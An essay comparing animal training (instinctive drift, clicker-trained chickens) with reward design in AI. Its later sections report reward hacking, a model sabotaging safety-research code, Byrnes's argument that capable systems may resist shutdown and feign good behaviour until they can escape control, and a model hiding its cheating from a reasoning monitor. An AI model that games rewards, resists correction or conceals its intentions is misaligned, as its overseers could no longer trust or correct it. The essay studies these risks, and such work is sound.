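The Brelands noticed that the intruding behaviours were each species' natural ways of getting food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and wash their prey, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The Brelands used the term instinctive drift for the gradual replacement of a trained behaviour by an instinctive one, even when this delays or prevents the delivery of food. This explains why the pigs worked harder for less food, and why hunger made the problem worse. It also goes against Bailey's maxim, because the Brelands got rooting and rubbing that they had never deliberately reinforced.

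The dancing chicken, ABE's best-known act, is a less clear case. The Brelands wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the birds scratched at the platform instead, and about a quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The company turned the scratching into a dance, and a bird might make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day. But a scratching chicken was still on the platform when the time ran out, so it got its food. The Brelands accepted that the food might have reinforced the scratching by accident, which Skinner had called superstition. A trainer could also see the scratching as the result of a loose criterion, which required the bird to stay on the platform but not to keep still. Neither explanation works for the pig, whose rooting only delayed its reward.

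Later researchers have linked these failures to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal for food much as it would to the food itself. *Animal emotion*, a paper on how to define emotion across species, compares them to pigeons that peck at a lit key when the light predicts food, even though they would get the food without pecking. On this view, the pig rooted at the coin because coins had come to predict food. This would explain the drift, and it suggests that good training could make the problem worse because it pairs the coin with food so reliably.

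The Brelands concluded that trainers cannot treat an animal as a blank slate, ignore differences between species, or assume that every response is equally easy to attach to every stimulus. Bailey says psychologists did not accept this at first, and in his conference talk he quotes Teitelbaum, who was still writing in 1966 that stimulus, response and reinforcement were "completely arbitrary and interchangeable". The 1961 paper does not show how common drift was, because the Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from their failures and gave percentages only for the chickens on the platform and at the capsule slide.

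Instinctive drift is an exception to the workshop rule that the trainer is at fault. A trainer who reviewed the pig's sessions for late clicks, loose criteria or stingy feeding might find nothing wrong, and the usual remedy of making the animal hungrier would fail. Bailey allows for this in his slides, where he writes that the trainer is only "most likely" to blame, and he tells students not to believe that all responses are equally likely. But he also tells them that any trainer can teach any animal any behaviour "given enough time", which is hard to reconcile with pigs that got worse the longer they worked. The trainer is still responsible for choosing the task, and the Brelands put the cage back when their birds chased the baseball.

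## The comparison with reward specification in AI

AI researchers have drawn on the psychology of animal learning for decades, but none appears to have written about the Baileys' workshops. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) traces this influence to Skinner through the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who developed reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto from the late 1970s. Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate and searched the literature on animal learning for ideas that engineers had missed. "It's basically instrumental learning," he said of reinforcement learning, using another name for operant conditioning.

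A few researchers also copied trainers' techniques. Touretzky and Saksida (1997), in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, argued that animals learned far more complicated behaviour than robots did, and tried to add what was missing. Their model included signals that gain value by predicting a reward, as a click does, and criteria that change during training. In simulation, the model learned a standard memory task in stages, much as rats and monkeys do, and they also used it to train a real robot. In 2002, Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at MIT built an animated dog that people could clicker-train. Behavior Analysis History's *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners* credits the Brelands of ABE with being the first to use a clicker on dogs.

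Nobody appears to have compared the workshops with reward specification part by part, so the parallels drawn here are an interpretation that AI researchers have neither proposed nor tested.

### Timing and credit assignment

Software rarely has the exact problem of the late click, because a program can record every action and the step at which each reward arrived. It has a related problem called credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions earned the reward. If a program writes 300 lines of code that fail a test, it gets one bad score that does not identify the faulty line.

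One common solution is to credit each action with all the rewards that follow it, counting later ones less. The credit for an action at step t is

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward to about 35 per cent of its value. As in Bailey's five-second diagram, all the earlier actions may share in the reward. With enough repetitions the shares sort themselves out, because irrelevant actions come before good and bad scores alike. The blind reporter's chicken probably learned to peck hard in a similar way. Developers of language models often use an even cruder method, giving every word of an answer the same credit.

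*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes feedback that works more like a trainer's click. Its author is a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years, using beeps as markers. A person would mark the point at which the model's reasoning first went wrong, instead of giving the whole response a thumbs up or down. The model would go back to just before that point, try again, and earn a reward if it did better. The person could also pick a better continuation from the model's ten most likely ones. The neuroscientist expects this to change mainly the parts of the model responsible for the mistake, but has not tested it and writes as an outsider to AI.

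AI developers had already tried feedback on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. They used the labels to train a model to grade solutions, and compared it with a grader trained only on whether final answers were correct. For each problem, each grader chose the attempt it rated highest from many. The grader trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, and the other for 72 per cent. This is good evidence that marking steps helps a grader, but the researchers did not use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions.

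The Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding intermediate steps while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave it up. In their 2025 report, its researchers wrote that steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and that using a model as the judge invited reward hacking. They rewarded mainly final answers instead, and R1 still became a strong reasoner. Judging the steps of a long proof can be harder than spotting the peck that deserves a click, because a reader may not know which line is wrong. The case for markers such as clicks is also unsettled in animals. According to *How clicker training works* (2019), only one of five studies found that animals learned faster with a signal and food than with food alone.

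### Criterion and the thing measured

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of a bad criterion, in which the company trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A human player would try to finish the race, but the program was rewarded for its score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

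In the workshops' terms, the rewards arrived on time and often enough, but for the wrong behaviour. Anyone watching the boat could see this within seconds, much as a student sees a hen peck the laser light. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought training was going well. A chicken trainer who counted rewards without watching the bird could make the same mistake.

A chicken trainer also changes the criterion as the bird improves, whereas developers often fix a reward function for a whole training run. People seem to change the criterion without being told to. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues asked volunteers recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid. The researchers made the dog's behaviour improve for some volunteers, stay the same for others, and get worse for the rest, with the same behaviour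 at the end for everyone. Volunteers who had seen the dog improve tended to reward that final behaviour, while the others tended to punish it.

A program that treats such feedback as a fixed score can draw the wrong conclusion. If a trainer stops praising a behaviour because the dog now does it reliably, the program may calculate that the behaviour has become less valuable. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore wrote a learning algorithm that interprets feedback as a judgement of the action relative to the learner's usual standard. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage:

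A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total reward the learner can expect after taking action a in situation s, V is what it can expect if it behaves as usual, and the advantage is Q minus V. A peck that is typical for the hen has an advantage near zero, however good it is, and one that is better than usual has a positive advantage. Rewarding actions by their advantage is close to what a trainer does when shaping a hen. The group used the algorithm to teach a real robot several behaviours, so a criterion that changes during training need not be a defect if the algorithm is designed for it.

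### Rate and sparse reward

A hen that earns too little food leaves the table, but a program that earns too little reward keeps running and may learn nothing. Researchers call this the problem of sparse reward. If a program succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who runs 100 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any success. Without a success, every attempt gets the same score.

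Sparse rewards can work when a program gets enough practice. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for individual moves. According to Crair, it improved over 40 days to what its developers called superhuman performance. It played against itself, so one side won every game and the program could learn something from each one. A hen could not play millions of games, and a program learning to run a laboratory would not have an opponent of exactly its own strength.

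For harder cases, developers can do as the workshops do and reward progress towards the goal. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) explains mathematically why learning the parts of a task first can make the whole task faster to learn, though the benefit depends on the task's complexity. Rewards for progress can also introduce new errors. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for moving closer. An early version rode in circles, because it was rewarded while approaching the goal and not penalized while moving away.

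Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to keep extra rewards from teaching a program to go in circles. The developer gives each situation s a value Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the program moves from s to a new situation s′. If the discount factor γ is 1, the extra rewards for circling back to the starting point add up to zero. The best strategy for the original task therefore stays the best with the extra rewards. Chicken trainers prevent circling more simply, by tightening the criterion for a reward.

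### Training, checking and trying again

In his Copenhagen slides, Bailey credits the trainer Susan Garrett with adding "Review!" to his "Think! Plan! Do!" sequence. AI developers similarly train a system, inspect what it does, change the reward function or the training tasks, and train again. With this cycle, developers would have quickly caught the reward error in the racing boat example.

*Reinforcement could end us* (2025), published by the Association for Behavior Analysis International, urges behaviour analysts to test how AI systems respond to simple schedules of reinforcement, as they once tested pigeons. It suggests that a programme of studies that took years with animals could be finished in a day. However, even when training is fast, errors may still take a long time to find. In the workshops, a student and a partner watch nearly every peck, whereas nobody can read all the answers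 a large language model produces in training. Developers have to rely on samples, summary scores and other programs.

Repeated correction can also make the reward function worse. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, lists both shaping and trial-and-error design as causes of misalignment in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. He and Serena Booth led a group that studied trial-and-error design in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They found that a reward function could be overfitted to one learning algorithm, meaning it worked well with that algorithm and its settings but badly with others. A developer who keeps adjusting the rewards until the program succeeds may therefore end up with rewards that suit the program's learning algorithm but don't describe the task correctly.

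Booth, Knox and colleagues also watched experts design reward functions. The experts typically scored each action by how good it was in each situation. But a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so repeated small rewards for a harmless action can add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. The boat in the lagoon exploited a similar mismatch.

The workshops teach people to judge one action at a time. This may suit hens, and some programs, because they respond strongly to immediate rewards. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), people used rewards and punishments to train virtual dogs that could only move left or right. People taught fairly well, though not optimally, when the dogs learned quickly from each reward and gave little weight to later ones. This suggests that habits learned from training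 chickens would transfer best to programs that also respond mainly to immediate rewards, but developers often want systems that plan far ahead.

### Correct rewards and the wrong lesson

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, shows that a language model can learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheated. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who co-wrote it, later suggested the neuroscientist's review of operant conditioning.

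The researchers gave a model programming problems along with an instruction that encouraged it to exploit the tests. They discarded every solution that did so, then trained the model on the remaining honest solutions without showing it the instruction. Afterwards it exploited tests more often, even on problems of the same kind. The researchers think this happened because the model's written reasoning still focused on the tests and how to pass them, so training strengthened that reasoning along with the honest answers.

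Food can strengthen unintended behaviour in a hen too, but her trainer can see what she is doing. In this experiment, checking the final answers would have revealed nothing wrong. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to cheat when they collected its solutions, and they trained it on selected examples instead of using full reinforcement learning. It shows that correct rewards are not always enough to prevent unintended behaviour, but not how often such behaviour develops in ordinary training.

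Work at Anthropic suggests that the circumstances of a reward matter in ordinary training too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. When the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in unrelated tests, including one where it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. A language model may therefore learn something more general from a reward error than a hen does when it learns to peck the wrong dot, so a developer cannot judge the damage from the faulty task alone.

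### Errors that a system can hide

The workshops depend on trainers being able to see their mistakes in the bird's behavior. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that AI developers will eventually lose this advantage. He agrees that they can now correct a system like the racing boat by watching it, turning it off and changing its rewards. But he argues that a system that plans well enough will try to avoid being shut down or edited, because either would interfere with its goals. It might behave well until it had a chance to escape control, and developers would then have no second chance to correct it.

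Byrnes thinks the usual kind of reward makes this more likely. In *Reward Function Design*, he uses the term "behaviorist rewards" for those that depend only on what an outside observer can see. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks, and its developers catch and penalise 90 of the cheats. The other ten earn full marks. In the workshops' terms, the developers have clicked ten times for the wrong dot, each time rewarding a cheat that was hard to spot. Training then teaches the model to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest.

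A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that developers would soon fix the cheating seen in 2025 models because they had strong incentives to do so. He also suggested that they might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, became so strong partly because the rules of those games leave little room to cheat. Byrnes largely agreed about the models of the time, since developers can readily penalise flagrant lying. He is more concerned about future systems that keep learning and get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement. Another commenter expected patches to work in every case that developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

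The incentive argument is convincing for errors that customers notice, such as code that doesn't run. It is weaker for errors that nobody notices, because developers have little commercial reason to fix a fault they don't know about. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a further difficulty with systems that want high scores or whatever else leads developers to keep them. It predicts that people will probably notice these systems' early misbehaviour, but says the evidence may never be incriminating enough to make developers much more cautious.

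A system can also pass its tests and fail elsewhere without planning to deceive anyone. The neuroscientist's post describes a dog that sits on command in a training class but not at home, because it has learned the class as part of the cue. Trainers prevent this by varying the place, the person and the distractions. The neuroscientist recommends the same for AI models, which may behave differently when they recognise a test. Varied tests should help with a model that has learned too narrow a cue, but a model that deliberately hides its aims could still look for signs that it is being tested.

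Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a source of evidence that chicken trainers lack. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the value of this evidence in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model they had trained on programming tasks found two ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. A monitor model that read its reasoning caught 95 per cent of these cheats, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The researchers then used the first monitor in training, penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong enough training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheats.
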